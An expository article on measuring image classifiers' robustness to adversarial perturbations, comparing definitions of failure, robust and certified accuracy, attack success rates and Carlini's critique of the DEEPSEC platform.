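# Behaviour-based and data-based measures of a classifier's robustness under attack

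## What is being scored, and the two families of measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier, for example, might label a photograph "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this very well on ordinary photographs, but a change that a person would hardly notice can make them give a wrong label. Robustness is how well a classifier's performance holds up when its inputs change, whether because of an attacker, a dirty lens or bad weather.

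Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of a classifier's robustness under attack. They have built dozens, which fall roughly into two families. Some describe the classifier and what it does with altered inputs, and others describe the altered inputs themselves. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe that new attacks soon defeated most proposed defences, and they attribute much of this to incomplete evaluation with one or two simple scores.

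### Labels, logits and confidence

To a neural network, an image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. From that list the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and pᵢ is the network's confidence in that class. The class with the highest confidence is the predicted label.

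If a network gives logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", softmax yields confidences of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "cat". A slight change to the image might move the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, which changes the confidences to 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11 and the label to "dog". If all three original logits had doubled instead, the label would have stayed "cat" while the confidence in it rose to 0.86. The label depends only on which logit is largest, but confidence depends on the gaps between logits, so a perturbation can change confidence a lot without changing the label.

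### Norms and the perturbation budget

An attack adds a perturbation to the image, and a norm measures the size of that perturbation. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. In a toy image of four numbers, changing each by 0.03 gives an ℓ1 norm of 0.12, an ℓ2 norm of 0.06 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03. Changing only one number by 0.12 gives 0.12 under all three norms.

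The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. An ℓ1 budget of 0.12 permits both toy perturbations; an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 permits only the evenly spread one. With f(x) for the predicted label and y for the true one, an adversarial example x′ is an altered version of x that satisfies

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Budgets in different norms allow different attacks. Liu and colleagues allowed 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.03 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.66, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A claim that a network is robust "at 0.03" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states the norm.

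### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term "evasion attack" for altering a network's inputs after training. An untargeted evasion attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted one succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. Researchers use the term "corruptions" for changes that don't come from an attacker, such as noise, blur and snow.

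In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how the network's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees none of the internals and can typically only submit images and read back labels or confidences. A transfer attack gets around this limit: the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and tries them on the target, hoping the two networks share weaknesses. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, call this attack gray-box when the attacker trains the substitute on the available training data.

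Two white-box attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss J, a number that grows as confidence in the true label falls, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step moves the image outside the budget, PGD replaces it with the nearest permitted image.

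Iteration can make an attack much stronger. Gupta and Passerone attacked ConvNeXT-L, an image network with about 198 million parameters, on ten classes from the photograph collection ImageNet. The network labelled every clean image correctly, but with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, its accuracy fell to 89.4% under the one-step attack FGSM and to 8.4% under the iterative attack PGD. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Nicholas Carlini warns against ever using FGSM alone, because a network can learn to make the gradient point the wrong way around each image without changing anything more broadly. He suggests 1,000 iterations as a safe starting point.

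A network's accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker knows about it. In the 2021 preprint by Liu and colleagues, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 0.0% of images correctly under white-box PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. It classified 69.1% correctly when the researchers instead created the altered images by running PGD against a different network, Inception-V3.

### The division into data and model

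Liu and colleagues divide their metrics into data-oriented and model-oriented ones. (Later papers cite the framework as Guo and colleagues, because the 2023 journal version lists Jun Guo first.) Data-oriented metrics evaluate the test images by how much of the network they exercise and how visible their perturbations are. Model-oriented metrics evaluate the network, either by its behaviour, meaning the labels and confidences it outputs, or by its structure, which covers the decision boundary, the smoothness of the loss and the hidden layers. Accuracy under a given attack was already the main figure usually reported, and Liu and colleagues added the structural metrics because they thought outputs alone gave too little information.

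Much of the vocabulary predates the division into behaviour-based and data-based measures. In 2019 Xiang Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for running attacks and defences side by side. The project's web page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, half untargeted and half targeted, and 13 defences. DEEPSEC had ten "utility metrics" for attacks and five for defences. The attack metrics included the network's average confidence in the wrong label and the average size of the perturbation. The defence metrics compared a network's outputs with and without the defence.

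In DEEPSEC, utility meant usefulness to whoever runs the attack or the defence, so an attack scored well if it left the network very confident in a wrong label. Liu and colleagues used the same confidence measure but interpreted it as a weakness of the network. They moved perturbation size into the data-based family and classed all five defence metrics as behaviour-based. Carlini (2019) severely criticised DEEPSEC's experiments in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, but DEEPSEC's definitions remained in use.

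Gupta and Passerone use the same division in their survey of large pre-trained vision networks, but call the two families data-centric and network-centric. They drop the level that separated behaviour from structure, so confidence under attack and distance to the boundary fall under one heading. They also leave out a few of the metrics.

| Family | Group | Entries in Liu and colleagues | Kept by Gupta and Passerone |
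|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Coverage of the network | 3 | 2 |
| Data | Visibility of the perturbation | 3 | 3 |
| Model: behaviour | Accuracy on clean inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Model: behaviour | Accuracy and confidence under attack | 5 | 5 |
| Model: behaviour | Errors under corruption | 3 | 2 |
| Model: behaviour | Effects of adding a defence | 4 | 2 |
| Model: structure | Distance to the decision boundary | 2 | 2 |
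| Model: structure | Smoothness of the loss | 1 | 1 |
| Model: structure | Response of hidden neurons | 2 | 2 |

The entries add up to 24, although Liu and colleagues speak of 23 metrics. One of the entries for defences is itself a pair.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) instead divides robustness metrics into local ones, which concern the surroundings of a single input, and global ones, which concern the classifier's overall performance. It treats neuron coverage separately, as a check on whether a test was thorough enough.

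### A fact about the network, the attack or the images?

That disagreement over coverage points to a problem with the whole scheme. A robustness score may reflect the network, the attack, the test images or some combination of them, and the score's category in a taxonomy does not show which.

ConvNeXT-L's accuracies of 89.4% under FGSM and 8.4% under PGD each describe the network together with an attack, a budget and a set of images. Researchers would like to know its robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy does not depend on any attack, but nobody can try every perturbation, so an attack gives only an upper bound. PGD showed that the robust accuracy on those images was at most 8.4%, which means that FGSM had overstated it by at least 81 percentage points.

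Neuron coverage has features of both families. It is the share of a network's neurons, or of their activation ranges, that a set of test inputs exercises. Liu and colleagues count it as a data metric because they use it to judge the test set. But it is measured on the network's own neurons, and the ranges come from that network's activity on its training data, so the score changes with the network even if the test starts from the same photographs. In the 2021 preprint, after PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget, one coverage score was 86.8% for a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples and 71.0% for a network trained with TRADES, another defence. Some of that gap may come from the images, since PGD normally tailors its perturbations to the network under attack. If so, the score reflects the network, the attack and the test images together.

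Anyone who has the original and altered images can compute the visibility of the change without the network. However, Liu and colleagues average one of their visibility scores over successful adversarial examples only, so that score also depends on the network. Measures of structure and behaviour overlap within the model family too. Distance to the decision boundary counts as structure, but Liu and colleagues estimate it by moving an image until the predicted label changes, which is a test of behaviour.

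In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) propose the neuron coverage change rate, which measures how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when small random noise is added to an image. They point out that the result depends on the network, the image and the noise together. The score can therefore be used to compare networks on the same images, or images on the same network.

They used it both ways. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a normally trained network had clearly higher change rates than two networks trained on adversarial examples. The experiment shows that the score can distinguish a fragile network from a robust one, but it shows little about finer distinctions. Three networks per collection are few to base a ranking on, and the two robust CIFAR-10 networks were almost tied under PGD, at 47.19% and 47.32% accuracy. Change rates also varied widely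 between images, and on some images the fragile network's rate was as low as those typical of the robust networks.

Pu and colleagues therefore applied the score to the images to detect adversarial examples, which tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where a little noise has more effect. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images scored higher overall than clean ones, but the scores overlapped, and the researchers had to train a separate classifier on the neuron changes to tell the two apart.

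*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), which deals with tabular records instead of images, introduces a composite measure. It combines two error rates, each adjusted for the size of the perturbation, with the overall loss of performance under attack. An evaluator can average this measure over all the attacks or take the most damaging case. For ConvNeXT-L's accuracy, the average would be 48.9% and the worst case 8.4%. An average also makes the network look better when a weak attack is added to the list, even though the network hasn't changed.

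*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) tries to measure robustness without attacks, on the grounds that existing methods fail to reveal intrinsic properties of a model. Its score comes from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the network's output probabilities respond to small changes in the input. The score therefore doesn't depend on a choice of attack, but it still depends on the choice of images, because a network can respond sharply around one image and hardly at all around another.

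## A changed prediction is not the same as an error

The earlier condition for an adversarial example, f(x′) ≠ y, compares the classifier's label for the altered image with the true label of the original. Many papers instead check only whether the classifier's label has changed. The two tests agree when the classifier labels the original image correctly. But if a network labels a photograph of a dog "wolf" and then, after a little noise is added, labels it "dog", the prediction has changed but is now correct.

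### Three definitions of failure

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature into three main types. They write h(x) instead of f(x) for the predicted label and c(x) for the true label. The definitions differ in what h(x′) has to disagree with.

| Definition | x′ is a failure if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The classifier's label has changed |
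| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The new label differs from the true label of the original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The new label is wrong for the altered input itself |

The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Under that definition, an attacker tries to push an input into this region.

Each definition comes with two scores. Risk is the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into failures with a budget r. Robustness, in this narrow sense, is the average distance an attacker has to move an input to cause a failure. For the error region:

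Riskᵣ(h, c) = Prₓ[some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

Rob(h, c) = Eₓ[the smallest r at which such an x′ exists]

Prₓ is the probability over inputs x from the distribution of interest, and Eₓ is the average over them. The other two definitions use the same formulas with their own condition in place of h(x′) ≠ c(x′). If no x′ at any distance meets the condition, the distance to failure is infinite. With a budget of zero, the attacker cannot change the input, so error-region and corrupted-instance risk both equal the ordinary error rate, while prediction-change risk is zero however inaccurate the classifier is.

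The three definitions are equivalent under two assumptions. The first is initial correctness, h(x) = c(x) for every original input x. The classifier's original label is then the true one, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. The second, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that c(x′) = c(x) for every permitted x′. Small changes then never alter the true label, so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent.

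Truth proximity is usually a reasonable assumption for photographs and small budgets, since a person still sees a dog in a slightly altered photograph of one. Initial correctness fails for nearly all classifiers, because they make mistakes on clean images. The most important difference on image benchmarks is therefore between prediction change and corrupted instance.

The error-region definition comes closest to what people mean by a mistake, but it is the hardest to measure because it requires a true label for every altered input. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that such labels usually don't exist, so they adopt the corrupted-instance definition. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, makes the same choice. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other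 definitions can approximate the error region, but want to keep the definition of robustness separate from the methods for estimating it.

### When the true label changes

Suppose the true label of a number is its sign, and a classifier labels every number correctly. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves the input from 0.2 to −0.3, and the classifier switches from "positive" to "negative", as it should. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, this correct answer counts as a failure. A perfect classifier has zero risk at every budget and infinite robustness under the error-region definition.

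The prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests can also miss errors. A classifier that still answers "positive" at −0.3 passes both, although its answer is now wrong.

Liu calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the input's true class and "irrelevant" if it does not. A good classifier should change its prediction when the perturbation is relevant and keep it otherwise. Size alone does not separate the two kinds, since even a tiny perturbation can be relevant when the input lies close to the true boundary between classes. Liu works out an extreme case in which a quantum classifier sorts states of a quantum system into two equally common classes, and the perturbation swaps the states of one class for those of the other. Corrupted-instance accuracy is then one minus ordinary accuracy, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 5%, and a more accurate one scores even lower.

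Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ on a problem simple enough for exact formulas. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which labels a string 1 if every position in a fixed set holds a 1, and 0 otherwise. The classifier is also a monotone conjunction, but its set of positions may be different.

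Say the classifier names p positions and the true rule names t. A random string has on average p/2 zeros among the classifier's positions, and an attacker must flip all of them to change the prediction from 0 to 1. If there are no zeros, a single flip changes it from 1 to 0. Prediction-change robustness is therefore exactly

p/2 + 2⁻ᵖ

Corrupted-instance robustness lies between p/4 and p + ½, so it also grows with the length of the classifier's rule. Error-region robustness depends on the shorter of the classifier's rule and the true rule. It lies between min(p, t)/16 and min(p, t) + 1, unless the classifier has found the true rule, in which case it is infinite.

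The difference is large when the classifier includes too many positions. For example, if strings have 100 bits and the true rule has 20 positions, a classifier that includes all 100 positions labels only the string of 100 ones as 1. Reaching that string from a random one takes about 50 flips, and the prediction there is correct because the string also satisfies the true rule. An attacker can cause a real error with about 10 flips, by turning the zeros among the 20 relevant positions into ones. The true label is then 1, but the classifier still predicts 0 because of the zeros among the other 80 positions. Prediction change and corrupted instance both overstate this classifier's robustness about fivefold.

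FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces such a classifier. It starts with a rule that names every position and drops a position whenever it holds a 0 in a training string labelled 1. Diochnos and colleagues trained it on 7,232 random strings of 100 bits, for 30 different sizes of the true rule, with 500 runs for each size. If the true rule has 20 positions, only about one string in a million has the label 1. The training set almost never contained one, so the algorithm kept all 100 positions. Its error rate on random strings was tiny, because the correct label is nearly always 0. Initial correctness almost held, and prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were almost the same, at about 50 flips. Truth proximity failed, and error-region robustness was only about t/2.

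When the true rule had eight positions or fewer, FIND-S found it exactly, so error-region robustness was infinite. The formula for prediction change gives about four flips for a rule with eight positions. Prediction change therefore understated robustness for short rules, although it had overstated it for long ones.

With another learning algorithm, the three robustness values almost coincided when the true rule had 20 or more positions. This "swapping algorithm" improves its rule by adding, removing or exchanging positions, and in this experiment its rule could contain at most eight. An attacker who sets the classifier's eight positions to 1 changes its prediction to 1, but the longer true rule almost certainly still gives 0, so the changed prediction is an error. How well a changed prediction indicates error therefore depends on where the classifier's mistakes lie, which an evaluator without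 true labels does not know. Random bit strings are very different from photographs, and Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images. The study shows that the definitions can give very different robustness values, but not how often they do so for trained image networks.

### When the classifier starts out wrong

A network may label a photograph of a dog "truck" and keep that label under every permitted perturbation. It never fails on that image under the prediction-change definition, but it fails under the other two definitions even before an attack, because the label is wrong.

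Wang and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier measure, the probability that random noise around a single input changes the prediction. A network that always makes the same wrong prediction gets a perfect score on that measure. Their replacement compares the prediction for each noisy input with the true label and averages over the whole data distribution, so it amounts to the error rate under random noise.

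The extreme case is a constant classifier, such as one that answers "cat" for every image in a collection with ten equally common classes. Its prediction-change risk is zero and its corrupted-instance risk is 90% at any budget. Its error-region risk is 90% at zero budget and rises if the budget is large enough to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else.

Average distance is even less informative here. Under the corrupted-instance definition, 90% of the images are failures at distance zero. The other 10% are cats, and no perturbation changes the classifier's output on them, so their distance is infinite, which makes the average over all images infinite too. A classifier with 10% accuracy therefore has infinite robustness under this definition, even though the definition uses the true labels.

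The theory also needs an exception for constant classifiers. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, studied "concentrated" spaces, such as random bit strings, in which any set holding at least half of the probability lies close to almost every point. If a classifier in such a space is wrong on some fixed share of inputs, small perturbations can move almost all inputs into the error region. Diochnos and colleagues had calculated that for strings of 10,000 bits and an initial error rate of 1%, about 117 flips per string are enough to raise the error rate to 50%.

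Unlike the error-region theorem, the matching theorem for prediction change applies even to a classifier with no initial error. However, the classifier must not be constant, and the bound weakens as a single label comes to cover nearly all inputs.

A classifier that ignores most of its input can look stable for the same reason a constant classifier does. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, give an example from a different field, where the task is to identify which of seven encryption methods produced an encrypted file. One of their classifiers is a fixed rule based on file size. For instance, if the size is a multiple of 8 bytes but not of 16, the rule predicts an older family of ciphers with 8-byte blocks. Another is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, trained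 on statistical and structural features of the files.

Ibrahim and Salama altered 700 files in several ways and recorded the share whose predicted label changed. This is the label-change rate, which they call the flip rate.

| Change to the file | File-size rule | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| One random byte altered | 0% | 4.3% |
| Ten random bytes altered | 0% | 8.6% |
| Final 16 bytes inverted | 0% | 5.4% |
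| 16 zero bytes at the end | 0% | 71.4% |
| 16 zero bytes at the start | 0% | 76.1% |
| File size manipulated | 100% | 100% |

The file-size rule has a lower flip rate than the forest under every change except the last, where they tie. But the rule classified only 44% to 51% of the 700 files correctly, depending on how it broke ties, while the forest classified 61.6% correctly. Ibrahim and Salama call the rule's stability vacuous because the rule never reads the bytes. The tie in the last row supports them, since every prediction flips when the change affects file size, the only thing the rule depends on.

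The forest's flip rates are also ambiguous, because some of the flips may have been improvements. If the forest was right on 61.6% of the unaltered files in this test, as it was in cross-validation, then at most 61.6% of the files could have gone from a right label to a wrong one. A flip rate of 76.1% would then mean that at least 14.5% of the files flipped from a label that was already wrong.

### Five outcomes for each image

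Resolving that ambiguity takes a record of both predictions for each input. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, match each image's clean prediction with its perturbed one, which leaves five possible outcomes. Here they are for an invented test of 100 images:

| Outcome | Clean label | Perturbed label | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 50 |
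| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 30 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 2 |
| Persistent error | wrong | the same wrong label | 10 |
| Changed error | wrong | another wrong label | 8 |

The familiar scores are sums and differences of these counts:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50 + 30 | 80% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 50 + 2 | 52% |
| Accuracy drop | 30 − 2 | 28 points |
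| Label-change rate | 30 + 2 + 8 | 40% |
| Success rate among initially correct images | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |

One could truthfully say that the perturbation "affected" 28%, 37.5% or 40% of the images, depending on the measure. The accuracy drop (28%) subtracts corrections from harmful flips. The label-change rate (40%) adds them and also counts wrong labels that changed to other wrong labels. The success rate (37.5%) excludes the 20 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

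The definitions by Diochnos and colleagues also give different totals when applied to this one perturbation of each image. There are 40 failures under the prediction-change definition. The corrupted-instance definition gives 48, which are the 30 harmful flips, the 10 persistent errors and the 8 changed errors. Only 38 images are failures under both. If the perturbation doesn't change the true labels, the error-region definition also gives 48.

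Wei and colleagues point out that one degree of freedom can remain even when a report gives clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the label-change rate. In the example, if H is the number of harmful flips, a net loss of 28 correct answers means there are H − 28 corrections, and a label-change rate of 40% then leaves 68 − 2H changed errors. Neither number can be negative, so H can be anything from 28 to 34, and the success rate among initially correct images can be anywhere from 35% to 42.5%. With H = 34, for example, there are 46 retained correct answers, 6 corrections, 14 persistent errors and no changed errors, and all three published figures stay the same.

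With only two classes, the label-change rate and the accuracy drop are enough to calculate the rate of harmful flips. A wrong label that changes must become the right one, so there are no changed errors, and the rate of harmful flips is half the sum of the two figures. With more classes, publishing the five counts shows how many flips were harmful and adds only one line to a table.

### Why a worst-case count has no corrections

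The two corrections are possible because the test used one fixed perturbation of each image. If the perturbation is a set amount of blur, for example, each image has exactly one blurred version, and the blur may remove whatever caused the error. Accuracy can even be higher on the perturbed images than on the clean ones if the perturbation corrects more predictions than it makes wrong.

Robust accuracy measures the worst case, so an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Every budget includes a perturbation of size zero, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any change already counts as an error. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as the budget grows.

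The 100-image test becomes a small worst-case test if the attacker can choose, for each image, between the original and its one perturbed version. The two corrected images now count as failures, because the attacker leaves them unaltered. Accuracy is 50% instead of 52%, and the drop is 30 points, one for each harmful flip. Giving the attacker more perturbations to choose from could lower accuracy further but not raise it.

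A worst-case count of changed predictions can still include corrections. If the classifier labels a dog "wolf" and some permitted perturbation changes the label to "dog", the change counts as a failure under this definition. A high worst-case label-change rate therefore shows that many images lie close to a boundary between two of the classifier's labels, but not which side of the boundary is correct.

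### Counting without true labels

The label-change rate doesn't require true labels, which is reason enough to use it in some evaluations. A company might have millions of images from its users and no budget for labelling them, or an outside tester might see only the labels that a black-box system returns. Both can still perturb the inputs and count how often the predicted label changes. The rate is also useful when consistency is itself the goal, and researchers use a version of it on sequences of gradually changing noisy images.

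*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* uses the label-change rate for black-box testing and acknowledges that this rate does not show whether the new prediction is right. The paper calls the measure "misclassification rate", which is misleading because it counts wrong predictions that become right and omits wrong predictions that do not change.

In that paper's own experiment the name did little harm. The test used 1,000 records of network traffic and a classifier that was right on 99.3% of them. Three attacks that respected the format of the data gave the following results:

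| Untargeted attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop | Label-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 11.3% | 88.0 points | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 57.3% | 42.0 points | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 90.1% | 9.2 points | 9.4% |

The last two columns are close because the classifier made almost no errors before the attack. The label-change rate can exceed the accuracy drop only when inputs that were misclassified before the attack change label. Each one that changes to another wrong label adds one to the difference, and each one that changes to the right label adds two. The difference therefore cannot be larger than twice the clean error rate, or 1.4 percentage points here. Under A2PM it was 1.2 points, or 12 records. Only seven records were misclassified before the attack, so at least five of them must have been classified correctly under attack.

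By the same arithmetic, a label-free count of changed predictions is more informative when clean accuracy is high. If clean accuracy is 99.3% and 40% of predicted labels change, accuracy must have fallen by 38.6 to 40 points, and true labels for the perturbed test would add almost no information. If clean accuracy is 80%, as in the 100-image example, the same 40% is compatible with any drop from zero to 40 points. Labelling a random sample of the inputs whose prediction changed would narrow that range. The other inputs do not need labelling, because they do not contribute to the drop as long as their true labels have not changed.

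## Robust accuracy and attack success rate

For n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, robust accuracy at a budget ε is

RA(ε) = (number of images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n

Robust accuracy is hard to calculate exactly because the classifier must be right for every permitted version of an image. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker set each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph to any of up to 17 levels. One photograph then has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. No known method is therefore fast in every case, so evaluators calculate bounds instead.

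### Bounds from above and below

As FGSM and PGD showed on ConvNeXT-L, accuracy under attack can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. Certified accuracy errs in the other direction. It is the share of images for which a mathematical proof rules out every permitted perturbation that would cause an error. Together the two figures bracket the true one:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

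One way to build such a proof is to compute, layer by layer, a range that each neuron's output cannot leave while the input stays within the budget. These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons, a and b, both copy the same pixel value, and the network gives the right label whenever 1 + a − b is positive. Since a and b are always equal, no perturbation can change the label. But a proof that treats the two ranges separately has to include the case where a falls while b rises. With a budget of 0.4, the lowest value of 1 + a − b is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the proof succeeds. With a budget of 0.6, the lowest value is −0.2, and the proof fails on an image that no attack could break. Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often understate robustness considerably, especially if the network was not trained with certification in mind.

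With such training, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes a small five-layer network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images withstand the attack without being certified. The trade-off is a clean accuracy of just 44.73%. A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that computes it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

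### Ten images and three attacks

Because attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, an evaluator should combine the results of several attacks image by image. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly before any attack, and the evaluator tries three attacks with the same budget.

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy under this attack alone | Accuracy once all attacks so far count |
|---|---|---|---|
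| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% | 30% |
| C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 0% |

Each of the three attacks leaves the network with 60% accuracy, so its average accuracy and its accuracy under the most damaging attack are both 60%. But its robust accuracy on these images is 0%, because every image has a permitted perturbation that fools the network.

An attacker who can try all three attacks on each image reduces accuracy to 0%. The average is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one attack at random and gives up if it fails. The gap between the two figures depends on how much the attacks overlap in the images they fool. If A, B and C had all fooled images 1 to 4, the per-image worst case would also have been 60%.

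### Which images count as successes

Attack success rate sounds like the plain complement of accuracy under attack, but papers divide by different totals. In the worst-case version of the earlier 100-image test, the network labels 80 images correctly before the attack and 50 after it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by the whole test set:

ASR = misclassified images / all images = 50 / 100 = 50%

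The 20 images that were wrong from the start count as successes here. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, leave those images out:

ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy) = 1 − 50/80 = 37.5%

The choice between robust accuracy and attack success rate can reverse a ranking of classifiers. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison were trained on adversarial examples from the attacks NI-FGSM and Jitter. The test used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

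| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR, initially correct images | ASR, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | 81.33% | 67.13% | 17.46% | 32.87% |
| Jitter | 72.11% | 60.36% | 16.29% | 39.64% |

The Jitter network is the more robust of the two by the published success rate, but its accuracy under attack is almost seven percentage points lower because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. The success rate counts only images that were initially classified correctly, which isolates the effect of the attack. This is useful for comparing attacks on one network, but comparing networks also requires their clean accuracy.

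Even "accuracy" can be defined inconsistently. Liu and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy" as the share of adversarial examples that the network misclassifies under white-box attacks, but as the share it classifies correctly under black-box attacks. Their tables give the share classified correctly in both cases. The undefended network scores 0.0% under white-box PGD, which by the printed formula would mean that it misclassified none of the adversarial examples.

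### Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC

In his 2019 critique of DEEPSEC, Carlini identifies almost all of these mistakes. His most basic objection is that DEEPSEC created adversarial examples against an undefended network, tested the defended networks on them, and described the result as white-box robustness. In an unfinished draft of the critique, he compares this to calling a computer secure because it stores its bytes in a new order. All existing malware would fail on that computer, but an attacker could rewrite the malware to work on it.

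Accuracy on replayed examples can overstate a defended network's robustness as much as an undefended one's. In the journal version of Liu and colleagues' paper, a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples kept 77.1% accuracy against transferred ℓ∞ examples but only 35.1% against PGD aimed at the network itself.

DEEPSEC then averaged over attacks. It ranked a defence called NAT first on CIFAR-10 for average accuracy, although stronger attacks had already shown NAT to be weaker than PGD adversarial training in every norm tested. Some averages also mixed threat models, so they measured accuracy against an attacker who chooses norms and attacks at random, which no real attacker would do. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would then mean that the attacker fails 60% of the time after drawing a norm (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time, and ℓ0, the count of changed numbers, 5% of the time) and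 then one of the attacks for that norm.

DEEPSEC also used inconsistent denominators for its success rates. The least-likely-class attack, LLC, takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many. To test a network trained on PGD examples, DEEPSEC replayed only the examples that had fooled the undefended network, which were 134 out of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. It reported success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, so the weaker attack looked more than twice as strong, even though LLC fooled the defended network only about 52 times and ILLC 163 times. DEEPSEC did not test the other 866 LLC examples on the defended network, so LLC's success rate on all 1,000 is unknown.

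Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs of the same attack on the same network would therefore often differ by ten points, but DEEPSEC published no error bars. Its attacks were also weak: it reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. For PGD at that budget, DEEPSEC reported 82.4%, although earlier work had reached 100%. Its version of PGD adversarial training mixed in clean images, used a network that was too small, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

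DEEPSEC also tested unreasonably large ℓ∞ budgets. They went up to 0.6 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey. Truth proximity then fails, because the altered image no longer has its original label. In one table, an attack with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2. This should be impossible for a competent attack, because the larger budget permits every change the smaller one does.

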